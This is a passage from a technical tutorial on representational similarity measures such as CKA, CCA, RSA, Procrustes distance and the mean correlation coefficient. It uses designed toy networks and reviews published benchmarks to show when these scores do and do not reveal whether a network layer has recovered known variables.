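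In a larger test, Cui and colleagues measured how often each index scored a pair of trained networks clearly above pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA did so for 0% or 28% of the pairs, depending on how the random networks were made, while corrected CKA did so for every pair. From the fifth block on, neither version exceeded 4%. The correction assumes that input similarity has an additive, linear effect, which may not hold in deeper layers. The later layers may also have really differed, since the networks had learned different classes.

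In a designed environment, the correction can remove what the experimenter wants to test. Suppose the raw images vary a hundred times as much with position as with size, so that K⁰ is proportional to B's similarity table. Subtracting αK⁰ from the ground truth's table leaves weights of 0.99 on size and −0.01 on position. Step 3 discards the position term, so the corrected score would test only for size. B would have no score at all, because the subtraction would reduce its table to zeros. Corrected CKA measures what a layer adds to the geometry of its input, rather than whether the layer recovered the ground-truth variables.

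It is safer to subtract the similarity table of a known nuisance variable that does not correlate with the ground truth. For D, regressing on the background's table gives α = 9, and subtracting the background's contribution leaves exactly the ground truth's table.

### When categories dominate the score

Besides links between variables, broad categories among the inputs can be a problem. *Dogs aren't Cars*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that CKA between image models mostly measures whether they separate the same broad categories. Each image's activations are the sum of its category's average and a deviation from that average. If the images include dogs, cars and furniture, the averages dominate the similarity table, and any competent classifier separates those categories. If all the images belong to one category, centering removes its average and leaves only the deviations. The lowest-capacity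 models agreed most closely on varied images, which *Dogs aren't Cars* attributes to their lack of room for anything beyond the categories.

*Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* describes the winning entry in a challenge to find 1,000 images on which about 141 vision models would agree least. The entry used only pictures of 118 dog breeds and seven kinds of wild canid, and the average CKA between models was 0.45. A search through 6,250 candidates had also picked the images that lowered CKA most, so the restriction to canids does not account for all of the disagreement.

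A designed variable that separates the inputs into distant groups has the same effect as a category, and keeping only one group removes the effect in the same way. Position has this effect in networks B and C, which have almost the same CKA. If the experimenter keeps only the images with the shape on the right, B's CKA with size is 1 and C's is 0.

### Designing inputs without these links

Finding every confound in a set of photographs may be impossible. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, a 2024 workshop paper by Dujmović and others, recommends generating the inputs instead, so that the experimenter can break the links between the confounds and the variables being studied.

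**Crossing the variables** means showing the network every combination of their values equally often. Six variables with ten values each have a million combinations, so drawing each variable's value independently at random is usually more practical. When an agent explores an environment, its route can make variables such as position and heading correlated. The experimenter can avoid this by placing the agent in randomly chosen states.

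A network trained on images where large shapes appear only on the right may respond unpredictably to a large shape on the left. Its training also didn't require it to learn position and size as separate variables. An experimenter who claims that the network can separate them should vary them independently during training as well as in the test.

Some combinations of values may be impossible, such as an agent inside a wall. The experimenter should then report the correlations between the columns of Z, along with the R² for the part of each variable that the others do not predict. In the opening example, the layer that contains only z1 has an R² of 0.64 for size, but an R² of 0 for the part of size that position does not predict.

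The variables must also be independent of the input's surface features. Each combination of their values should appear with several backgrounds, textures and levels of brightness. Size needs particular care because a larger bright shape also makes the whole image brighter unless the shape's own brightness varies.

The experimenter can check for a surface link by fitting a regression on images that have the link and testing it on images that don't. When the background matches the size in 90% of the images used for fitting, C's R² for size is 0.64 on images with the same 90% match but −0.64 on balanced ones. B's R² is 1 on both.

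Another check is to change one variable while keeping everything else constant, including the background, and measure how far the activations move. Changing the size moves them by 2 in B and by 0 in C. The distance is more informative here than a similarity index, because CKA computed on just two inputs is always 1 if their activations differ.

### The scores of network E

Network E gets low scores even when the inputs are crossed. Its units are z1 and z1·z2. The first unit has a covariance of 1 with the ground-truth variable z1, and all other covariances between units and ground-truth variables are 0, so the numerator of CKA is 1. Each table has two uncorrelated columns with variance 1, so the denominator is √2 × √2 = 2 and CKA is 0.5. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so the mean CCA is also 0.5. A layer with the units z1 and u has the same two scores, although it contains no information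 about size.

The squared distances for RSA are:

| Pair of conditions differs in | Number of pairs | Ground truth | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Size only | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Changing only the position reverses both of E's units, but changing both variables leaves the product of the variables the same. Both lists of distances average 5.33. The ground truth's deviations from that average are −1.33, −1.33 and 2.67, and E's are 2.67, −1.33 and −1.33. The products of matching deviations add up to −5.33, and the squared deviations in each list add up to 10.67, so the Pearson correlation is −0.5. Without averaging over the backgrounds, the correlation is 0.30.

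E's scores are low partly because the experimenter described the environment by position and size. Position and a variable for "large on the right or small on the left" identify the same four combinations. If the experimenter had recorded that pair instead, E would have a CKA of 1 and A would have 0.5.

A few cheap measurements distinguish a different code from a missing variable:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
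|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, all images | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| CKA with size, shapes on the right only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 1 |
| R² for size, all images | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R² for the product z1·z2, all images | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

E's CKA with size is 1 whether the shape is always on the right or always on the left. But E encodes size with opposite signs on the two sides, so a regression fitted to the right-hand images gets every size wrong on the left, where its R² is −3. For A, the same regression has an R² of 1 on both sides.

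The last row of the table generalises to more variables. Any function of binary variables is a constant plus a weighted sum of the variables and their products. For k variables, these make 2ᵏ − 1 columns to predict, which is manageable when k is small. Continuous variables would need other functions, such as squares or sines.

### How many codes one function allows

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) work out exactly which hidden activations are compatible with a given function in a two-layer linear network. The first weight matrix, W₁, turns an input x into the hidden activations W₁x, and the second, W₂, turns those into the output W₂W₁x. Many pairs of matrices fit the training data equally well. Braun and colleagues divide them into four families, where the size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries:

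| Family | What it minimises, besides the training error | Similarities between hidden activations |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | the size of the product W₂W₁ | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | the size of the hidden activations plus that of W₂ | fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | the size of W₁ plus that of W₂ | fixed by the training data |

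The first two families constrain hidden activations so little that, in a task where the network places items in a hierarchy, one solution's activations form the shape of an elephant. Its outputs are correct, but the similarities between the items' activations do not reflect the hierarchy. In the last two families, these similarities always reflect it.

They also moved networks at random through the solutions of each family. RSA scores involving a least-squares solution fluctuated unpredictably, even between networks that computed the same function. Scores between solutions from the last two families stayed constant, but were below 1 when the two solutions came from different families, because a minimum weight-norm solution's geometry also depends on the statistics of the inputs.

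Noise can favor one family of solutions over the others, depending on where it enters the network. Suppose a hidden unit outputs a·z1 and the next layer multiplies this by b to produce 10·z1, so ab = 10. Noise in the input passes through both weights and adds an error proportional to (ab)², which is 100 for every solution. Noise in the first weight is multiplied by b, so it adds an error proportional to b², and noise in the second weight adds one proportional to a². With suitable scaling, the total error from weight noise is a² + b², which is lowest when a and b are both √10. In this example, only noise in the weights determines how strongly the hidden layer encodes z1.

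Braun and colleagues prove that minimising the error from input noise requires a least-squares solution, which still allows almost any representational geometry. Performance on new data does not constrain the geometry either. Minimising the error from parameter noise, however, requires a minimum representation-norm solution.

A geometry fixed by the task may not match the ground truth. Suppose a network must output 10·z1 and z2. In the minimum representation-norm solution, the hidden layer represents z1 with 10 times the variance of z2, because the two layers of weights share the scaling. The layer's CKA with the ground truth is 0.77, although the network is optimal. The CKA would be 1 if the task weighted the two variables equally.

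The R² for size is more stable than the geometry. If a network's output includes size and the output layer is linear, size must be linearly readable from the last hidden layer in every solution. E's code therefore can't occur in that layer, though it can occur in an earlier one if a nonlinear layer follows.

Nonlinear networks can also change their internal activations without changing their predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, then changed its activations for 1,024 training images until the activations together resembled a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same. In a separate test, they changed networks in ways that preserve the output exactly, such as rescaling or duplicating units. Adding noise to the parameters harmed these networks more than the originals. However, Braun and colleagues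 do not have a full classification of solutions for nonlinear networks, and their theorems for linear networks describe exact optima, which training may not reach.

### Symmetric inputs

Some codes differ only in how they are lined up with the inputs. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four ReLU units that encode an angle on a circle. The units' preferred angles are 90 degrees apart, but the whole set can be rotated by any offset φ. If all angles are equally frequent, no offset is better than another, and a linear readout can recover the angle exactly at every offset.

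The similarities between activations depend on the offset φ. For two inputs 90 degrees apart, the dot product of their activations is sin φ · cos φ, which is 0 when each input lines up with one unit and 0.5 when each falls halfway between two. Even indices that are unaffected by rotations of the activations can therefore change with the offset, because rotating the units' preferred angles is not equivalent to rotating the activations.

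The same effect appeared in trained networks. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 autoencoders, networks that reconstruct their own input, on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. Pairs of networks whose offsets differed more had lower CKA (r = −0.91). A network's offset was almost unrelated to its reconstruction error (r = 0.03). Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also show that Cui and colleagues' correction can't remove this effect in general.

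More units reduce the dependence on the offset. When each unit responds to half the circle, the offset can change the cosine similarity of two inputs by at most 0.5 with four units, 0.10 with eight and 0.02 with 16. But training does not always use the available units. In some runs with 15 units, their preferred angles collapsed into four groups, and a penalty on activity silenced all but four units.

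A comparison with ground truth can avoid the problem if the test inputs cover the circle. Let Z contain the cosine and sine of the angle. With four test angles, 90 degrees apart, the CKA between Z and the four-unit code ranges from 0.82 to 1 as the offset changes. With angles spread densely and evenly around the circle, it is 0.97 for every offset. The similarity between two angles in Z depends only on how far apart they are, so shifting the whole code doesn't change its agreement with Z.

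Covering all the inputs does not help with A and E, which are also related by a symmetry. Exchanging large and small shapes on the left, while leaving those on the right alone, turns A into E and keeps all four combinations equally frequent. A linear classifier could identify the combination equally well from either network. But the exchange changes the distances in the ground truth, and it also changes the correct answers in a task that depends on size alone.

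### When the geometry is evidence

A low CKA or RSA score is therefore weak evidence that a variable is missing. If the R² for each variable is high, the layer contains the variables and only its geometry differs. If a variable's R² is also low, the next step is to test for products or other simple functions of the variables, and then to use a nonlinear probe of limited complexity. It is reasonable to conclude that the layer lacks the variable in any easily usable form only if these tests also fail on inputs where the variable varies.

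A high score is more informative if the inputs are crossed and the surface links broken. A CKA above the earlier limit of √((k − 1)/k) then rules out a layer that ignores one of the k variables, but it does not show how the network computes them or whether it will compute them on other inputs. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues added a training objective that changed how the units of MNIST networks were organised. RSA, CKA and Procrustes scores did not change significantly, although the networks differed in which parts of the input influenced their outputs. An experimenter has to intervene on the activations to find out whether a network uses a variable.

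The geometry is worth interpreting when something in training selects it, such as parameter noise or a penalty on large weights. Training may not reach the optimum that the theorems require, so it helps to train several networks from different random initializations and score each on the same inputs. If all the networks perform the task equally well but their similarity scores vary widely, the task does not determine the geometry, and a high score for one network may be due to its initialization. If the scores agree, the training procedure favours that geometry, though another procedure could favour a different one for the same task.

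## Testing the index on cases where the right answer is known

We can call network C's PWCCA of 0.91 an error only because we know that C contains no information about size. An experimenter doesn't know what a trained network contains, so it makes sense to try the index first on pairs of tables whose similarity is known. The index should respond when two tables differ in something that matters, which Ding and colleagues call sensitivity, but not when they differ only in something that doesn't matter, which they call specificity. It needs both properties, because an index that always returned 1 would be perfectly specific but would miss every difference that matters.

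Researchers have published several such checks since 2019. They disagree about which index is best, partly because they count different differences as important.

### Matching layers, 2019

Kornblith and colleagues ran their layer-matching test on ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer architecture. The test measures how often a layer's most similar layer in a separately trained network is the corresponding one. They left out the output layer, so a random guess among the other nine would be right 11.1% of the time.

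| Index | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, squared correlations | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| Mean CCA | 1.4% |

PWCCA did no better than guessing, and mean CCA did much worse. SVCCA did not reveal the order of the layers at any truncation threshold.

Differences in layer width may explain part of this failure. The widest layers have 16,384 activations per image. Over the 50,000 training images, an unrelated layer of that width would by chance have a mean squared CCA of about 0.33 with any narrower layer, which gives wide layers an advantage over the correct match.

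The results for Transformers fit this explanation. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten translation models whose 12 sublayers all had the same width, using 75,804 tokens. Every index did far better than the 8.3% expected from guessing. At three of the four points where they took activations within each sublayer, both PWCCA and mean squared CCA matched sublayers more accurately than linear CKA. After the attention or feed-forward step, for example, PWCCA was right 96.1% of the time and linear CKA 86.0%. The 2019 result therefore doesn't show that CKA is better than CCA for all networks.

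Layer matching also favors indices that are insensitive to differences that would matter in a test of recovery. The CKA between B and C is 0.9999, so if they were corresponding layers of two networks, CKA would match them and pass the test, even though only one of them contains size.

### Changes that affect function, 2021

Ding and colleagues began with two simple tests on BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 768 units. One tested specificity by comparing the layers of two models trained from different random seeds, averaging over five pairs. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better, placing the two seventh layers closer together than layers 7 and 4, or 7 and 10, of the same model.

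To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from a layer, starting with the smallest, and measured the distance between the original layer and what was left. They counted a deletion as detected once this distance exceeded the typical distance between networks trained with different seeds. They also trained a linear probe to classify the sentiment of sentences from the remaining components. In the last layer, the probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletions, compared with 50% for guessing.

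| Index | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the loss until only about 23 of the 768 components remained. It passed the specificity test but failed this one, while PWCCA did the reverse.

**Orthogonal Procrustes distance** did reasonably well on both. To compute it, center both tables and scale each so that its squared entries add up to 1. If one table has fewer columns, add columns of zeros. Then find the rotation or reflection R that brings the tables closest together:

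distance = min ‖Z − XR‖² = 2 − 2s

Here s is the sum of the singular values of XᵀZ. It is 1 for a perfect match, which gives a distance of 0. Like CKA, the distance is unaffected by rotating or uniformly scaling the original tables, but it is affected by stretching one direction.

CKA's numerator sums squared singular values, so a few strong directions can determine the score. Procrustes sums them without squaring, which gives weaker directions more weight. Compared with the ground truth, B has a Procrustes score s of 0.774 and C has 0.704, a gap ten times as large as the one between their CKA scores. D's score also rises, from 0.16 with CKA to 0.43 with Procrustes, but that is still low for a network that contains both variables.

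*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* confirmed the difference on five sets of recordings from monkeys. When the study replaced one principal component with noise of equal variance, CKA with the original fell in proportion to the square of that component's variance, whereas s fell in proportion to the variance itself. The effect adds up over many weak components. If a layer has one component with a variance of 100 and a hundred with a variance of 1, replacing the hundred weak ones with noise changes half of the total variance, yet CKA with the original layer is still 0.99, while s is 0.5. Yamins and Nayebi prove that a near-perfect CKA guarantees a good Procrustes alignment, but this example shows that the CKA must be much closer to 1 than 0.99 for the guarantee to hold.

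The simple tests assume that differences between seeds are unimportant. Ding and colleagues dropped this assumption and measured accuracy on a task instead. They chose the most accurate representation in each collection as the reference. They then computed the Spearman rank correlation, across the other representations, between distance from the reference and difference in accuracy from it. The table shows these correlations.

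| What varied | Accuracy measured | CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer, BERT | Probe, matching questions to answers | 0.876 | 0.763 | 0.862 |
| Seed and layer, BERT | Probe, sentiment | 0.905 | 0.829 | 0.890 |
| Seed and layer, image networks | Probe, CIFAR-100 | 0.507 | – | 0.485 |
| Seed and layer, image networks | Probe, house numbers | 0.372 | – | 0.363 |
| Seed and deleted components, BERT | Probe, sentiment | 0.751 | 0.870 | 0.860 |
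| Fine-tuning seed, BERT | Sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.462 | 0.568 | 0.551 |
| Both training seeds, BERT | Antonyms | 0.227 | 0.204 | 0.243 |
| Both training seeds, BERT | Numbers | 0.122 | 0.031 | 0.071 |
| Training seed, image networks | Corrupted images | 0.041 | – | 0.060 |

Ding and colleagues could not compute PWCCA for the image networks because there were fewer images than units. Procrustes was close to the best index on most rows and had the highest average for language, 0.580, compared with 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA.

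The row for misleading word overlap covers 100 models that were fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the fine-tuning seed. Their accuracy on the misleading sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, and PWCCA tracked these differences best. Some of the sensitivity to random seeds that counted against PWCCA in the specificity test therefore reflected real differences in the models' behavior.

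No index did well on the last three rows, which all show accuracy on inputs unlike the training data. This may be because accuracy varied less there than on the misleading sentences. It may also be harder to account for differences in pretraining and fine-tuning at the same time. High similarity on ordinary inputs did little to predict whether two networks would behave alike on unusual ones.

### Known systems in place of brains, 2022 and 2023

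Neuroscientists have a similar problem, since nobody knows what a brain region computes. Toneva, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain*, simulated two brain zones that responded to the same stimulus. Activity in each zone was a weighted sum of stimulus properties plus noise. The researcher's description of the stimulus included only some of these properties. Toneva and colleagues varied how similarly the two zones responded, then checked which measures changed.

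RSA between a zone and the stimulus description stayed flat as the true relation between the zones varied, and so did the accuracy of a regression from the description to each zone. However, the accuracy of a regression fitted to one zone and tested on the other did change.

The flat line is consistent with RSA working correctly, because each score described how strongly one zone was related to the stimulus, and two zones can be equally related to it through different properties. The same can happen with designed variables, as when a layer containing only z1 and a layer containing only z2 both have a CKA of 0.71 with the ground truth, although they have nothing in common. Equal scores for two networks are therefore no evidence that they recovered the same variables.

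*System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested whether the usual indices could identify the architecture of a brain-like system when one of the candidate models was correct. The study replaced the brain with a known image network and compared 3,000 of its units with six candidates: three convolutional networks, a recurrent network, a transformer and a mixer, which combines information from different parts of an image through fully connected layers. The correct candidate usually had the same architecture as the target but a different random seed.

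Linear regression usually gave the correct architecture the highest score, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers of three targets. For example, it confused ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, with the recurrent network. CKA always ranked the correct architecture first, though some wrong ones scored nearly as high. Its margin was larger when Han and colleagues used all the target's units instead of a sample.

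They summarised the margin as an identifiability index:

(score of the correct network − average score of the others) / (score of the correct network + average score of the others)

It was higher for deeper layers and for realistic images than for pictures of texture and noise. The texture set had only 135 images, while the other sets had about 3,000, so higher chance scores may partly explain its lower result. An experimenter with a designed environment should therefore test the index on the same inputs, and the same number of inputs, as the real comparison uses.

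Han and colleagues then asked more broadly whether the target used convolution or attention. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three targets that were not among those 26 networks. The two groups' CKA scores did not differ significantly for seven layers of a ResNet34 and seven layers of a large vision transformer. This is a failure if the aim is to identify the architecture, but it may be the right result for a test of recovery, because networks with different architectures can encode the same variables.

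The choice of inputs also matters for tests based on function, so an index may pass such a test on one set of images and fail it on another. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (*Training objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, 2024) measured CKA between 64 vision models on 23 datasets. On datasets from a single natural domain, pairs of models with lower CKA tended to differ more in accuracy. This relation varied widely on datasets that mixed several domains and was consistently weak on specialised datasets such as medical images.

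### A benchmark of 24 measures, 2025

By 2025, most similarity measures had passed some test that their inventors had chosen. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) applied the same six tests to 24 of them, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images.

Two of the tests use networks that differ only in their random seed, and check whether pairs that the index scores as less similar differ more in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three others compare groups of networks that differ in how random their training labels are, how reliably a shortcut feature in the input gives away the label, or how much data augmentation (training on altered copies of the inputs) was used. An index passes these three if it gives higher scores to pairs from the same group than to pairs from different groups. The last test checks whether the index scores nearby layers of a network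 as more similar than distant ones.

| Position among 24 measures, by median rank | Graphs | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| RSA | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Linear regression | 14 | 13 | 10 |
| SVCCA | 19 | 8 | 22 |
| PWCCA | 22 | 17 | 16 |
| Jaccard similarity of nearest neighbours | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| Distance correlation | 3 | 2 | 2 |

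Klabunde and colleagues conclude that no measure is best everywhere, and most measures' ranks varied a lot from test to test. A measure that compares each input's similarities to its nearest neighbours ranked first for graphs. Procrustes stayed in the top half, as the 2021 results suggested. Distance correlation, a close relative of CKA that uses distances instead of dot products, was the most consistent measure in the table, although few studies of neural networks use it.

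The shortcut test comes closest to testing designed variables, because the experimenters add a known feature to the inputs and control how useful it is. Its score is 1 if every pair from the same group is more similar than every pair from different groups. CKA scored 1.00 for one image network and one graph network, but only 0.38 for BERT, where the best measures reached 0.64.

Klabunde and colleagues checked that their networks behaved as intended, but point out that they could not fully control what the networks learned. Two networks from the same group may still solve the task differently. A low similarity score would then be correct but would count against the index. They also tested mainly final hidden layers, so their rankings of the indices may not hold for middle layers.

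More recent studies have not found a measure that is best overall either. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) tested new measures on ReSi and another public benchmark, and reports that performance depends heavily on the task. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) found that a combination of several measures recovered known groupings of models and brain regions better than any single one. It also notes that the individual measures are still needed to identify which properties make two representations similar.

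### Do these tests bear on recovery?

Nearly all of these tests compare one network with another, so their rankings are weak evidence about which index to use with designed variables. Linear regression shows the problem most clearly. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, tested how well four indices separated 35 vision models into families, such as convolutional networks and transformers. They measured separation with d′:

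d′ = (average score within families − average score between families) / √(average of the two variances)

RSA separated the model families with a d′ of 3.95, compared with 3.59 for a method that matches individual units, 3.03 for Procrustes and 2.02 for linear regression. In general, the more freely a method could transform one table to fit the other, the worse it separated the families. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the right answer in this test comes from human intuition, and that models from different families may really have similar representations. Yamins and Nayebi also cite a 2024 study by Bo and colleagues in which RSA and CKA tracked behaviour better than ridge regression did.

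If two families encode position and size equally well and differ only in how strongly they encode each, regression from activations to variables should give both the same score. This is an advantage when testing a claim of linear recovery, even though it would count as a failure in Wu and colleagues' test.

The deletion test bears more directly on recovery, because the probe showed that information had been lost. CKA's late response is good evidence that it can miss a variable in a trained network. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* also tested whether a decoder could read the animals' task variables from synthetic datasets. It measured how high each score had to be before the decoder could extract 90% of the task information available in the real recordings. For one set of recordings, this threshold ranged from less than 0.5 to almost 1, depending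 on the index. An angular version of the Procrustes score had to exceed 0.5 for one set of recordings and 0.8 for another. Even a cross-validated and regularised regression score could be close to 1 for synthetic data that encoded the task variables less well than the recordings did.

An experimenter therefore can't take a threshold for "good" similarity from another study. Finding one requires examples with the right variables, inputs and layer width, which are easy to produce in a designed environment.

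### Planting codes with known answers

A planted code is an artificial layer that contains known variables at known strengths. The layers below use z1, z2, the background u and a second nuisance variable v, which is independent of the others. The test is for linear recovery, and the third column gives the correct answer, which is known in advance. Procrustes scores are values of s.

| Units | Change | Linear recovery? | CKA | Procrustes | Mean squared CCA |
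|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1, z2, u | none | yes | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1 |
| the same three, rotated | rotation | yes | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1 |
| z1, 0.1·z2, u | size shrunk | yes | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1 |
| z1, z2, 3·u | background enlarged | yes | 0.16 | 0.43 | 1 |
| z1, v, u | size removed | no | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| 10·z1, v, u | size removed, position enlarged | no | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| z1, z1·z2, u | size recoded | no | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.5 |

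The **hit rate** is the share of layers containing the variables that score above a chosen threshold, and the **false-alarm rate** is the share of layers without the variables that score above it. With a threshold of 0.75, CKA has two hits out of four and no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 adds a third hit but also a false alarm from the layer with enlarged position, so no CKA threshold separates the two groups. Procrustes with a threshold of 0.42 has all four hits and one false alarm, while mean squared CCA with a threshold of 0.75 makes no errors.

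The correct answers depend on the claim being tested. If the claim is that the layer has the same geometry as the ground truth, a layer that shrinks the size variable should fail. CCA ignores such changes of scale, so it would give a false positive.

The scores in the table are exact values for the whole environment. Controls for a real comparison need to use the same number of inputs and units as that comparison, because chance agreement can change the result. For example, the version of C widened to 50 units scored about 0.75 on mean squared CCA with 100 inputs, so roughly half of such layers would pass the threshold that worked perfectly in the table.

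The most realistic controls start from the trained layer itself. The experimenter predicts each unit from size by regression, as in the earlier check that removed a variable, then alters the predictions and leaves the rest of the layer alone:

1. **Remove** size by giving each input the prediction that belongs to another input, chosen at random. This breaks the link with size but keeps the amount of variance. Simply deleting the predictions would also lower the layer's variance, and the index might respond to that instead.
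2. **Shrink** size by multiplying the predictions by 0.5, 0.1 and so on.
3. **Recode** size by replacing z2 with z1·z2 in the fitted equations.
4. **Rotate** the layer by multiplying the whole activation matrix by a random rotation matrix.

If the trained layer hardly encodes size, the experimenter has nothing to remove or shrink, but can add size at a known strength and increase it until the index responds. In network C, CKA would exceed 0.8 only if size had its own unit, with almost four times size's original range. A CKA below 0.8 would therefore be very weak evidence about whether a layer like C's encodes size.

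Researchers should repeat the random steps many times, with new shuffles, new rotations and, if possible, several trained networks. They can choose the threshold using half of the planted layers and measure the two error rates on the other half. Even if none of 100 layers without the variable passes, the upper 95% confidence limit on the false-alarm rate is about 3%. Reporting d′ as well shows how far apart the two groups' scores are without depending on a threshold.

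Both rates depend on which codes the experimenter plants. CKA would look much better than it does in the table if the set contained only rotated copies and complete removals. The report should therefore give the rates separately for each kind of change, especially for weakly encoded variables and strong nuisance variance, which are common in trained networks.

Planted codes are also simpler than the codes networks learn, so it helps to add a few trained controls. For example, the experimenter could train one network on a task that requires size and another on a task that doesn't. The second network may keep information about size anyway, so it should count as a case where linear recovery failed only if its R² for size on held-out inputs is close to 0.

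## Adding direct tests and writing up the result

An experimenter who can build a variable into a layer can also test for it there directly. Regressing size on the activations completely separates networks B and C, although their CKA scores are almost equal. Researchers comparing a network with a brain need an index because they have no list of variables to test one by one. An experimenter who designed the variables has that list, so they should run the direct tests first and use the index only for what it adds.

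### Regression in both directions

Predicting each variable from the activations tests linear recovery. The opposite regression, from the variables to the activations, measures how much of the layer's activity the variables account for. The experimenter fits every unit as a weighted sum of the variables, adds up the variances of the fitted values, and divides the sum by the layer's total variance.

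| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² for position, from activations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R² for size, from activations | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of activity explained by position and size | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Share explained by their four combinations | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1 |

The last row uses four predictor columns, one per combination of position and size, so a unit's predicted activity for an image is its average over all images with the same combination. This raises E's share from 0.5 to 1, so half of E's activity depends nonlinearly on the designed variables. D's share does not rise, so the rest of its activity has no such dependence.

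Neither direction is enough alone. The variables explain 99% of the activity in C, which lacks size, but only 18% in D, which contains both variables. CKA combines the two directions into one score, so a low value does not show which direction caused it.

R² can mislead when the variables influence one another. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, trained a model so that part of its representation would measure only the first of three causally related variables. That part predicted the first variable with an R² of 0.998, but also predicted the other two with 0.75 and 0.80. When they deliberately mixed the other two variables into the representation, its R² for them fell to 0.54 and 0.66, although one would expect it to rise.

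The proposed alternative, T-MEX, tests whether the representation still depends on each variable once the others are known, and counts how many results differ from the expected pattern. The count averaged 0.12 for the original representation and 2.00 for the corrupted one. It depends on the statistical test used for each variable, which can give wrong results. Where the environment allows it, crossing the variables avoids the problem.

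Redundant variables cause a different error. *Who Guards the Guardians?* describes a circuit by its temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A network that keeps temperature and current has lost no information, yet a linear probe for voltage will score below 1. A linear probe on Network A would fall short in the same way if the experimenter listed z1·z2 as a third variable.

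The experimenter should also test each probe on inputs from a new distribution, since the probe may rely on a correlation that held only in the original one.

### The mean correlation coefficient

None of the indices can test whether each variable has its own unit. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) can. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) sets out the usual procedure:

1. Compute the absolute correlation between every variable and every unit.
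2. Assign a different unit to each variable, choosing the assignment with the highest total correlation. A standard method, the Munkres or Hungarian algorithm, finds it without trying them all.
3. Average the correlations of the matched pairs.

In B, position matches the first unit and size matches the second, each with a correlation of 1, so the MCC is 1. In C, size can only match the background unit, with a correlation of 0, so the MCC is 0.5. Rotating A by 45 degrees lowers its MCC from 1 to 0.71, because each unit then mixes both variables.

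If the claim allows such mixing, the experimenter can align the tables before computing the MCC. *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) calls the ordinary MCC strong and defines a weak MCC, which is computed after a linear alignment found by CCA. The rotated A has a weak MCC of 1. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) fits the alignment on half the data and applies it to the other half to guard against overfitting.

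MCC also has weaknesses. Suppose a layer's units are 2·z1 + z2 and z1 + 2·z2. The layer's MCC is 0.89 if z1 and z2 are independent, but 0.98 if they have a correlation of 0.8. The units mix the variables in the same way in both cases. *Who Guards the Guardians?* proves that the MCC of a mixed code like this approaches 1 as the correlation between the variables approaches 1.

MCC is also lower when a variable is spread over several units. In the same paper's simulations, it fell from about 0.85 with two units per variable to about 0.65 with ten, even though the units together determined each variable. Some versions average only over matched pairs, so a layer consisting of z1 alone gets a perfect score. The average should run over all k variables.

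An unrelated layer with m units has an MCC of roughly √(2 ln m / n) on n inputs. For 512 units, that is 0.35 with 100 inputs and 0.11 with 1,000. The paper advises distrusting MCC when the number of units exceeds a tenth of the number of inputs, but its own formula implies that this rule is stricter than necessary for wide layers. A more serious objection to using MCC on an ordinary hidden layer is that variables are spread across units. MCC suits models with a few outputs that are each supposed to represent one variable.

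### Interventions

Regression and MCC show what a layer contains, but not whether the network uses it. Suppose two networks both have B's layer, but in one of them the next layer ignores the second unit. Every index and regression computed on B's layer gives the same result for both networks. To distinguish them, the experimenter has to change the activations and check whether the output changes as it would if the variable itself had changed.

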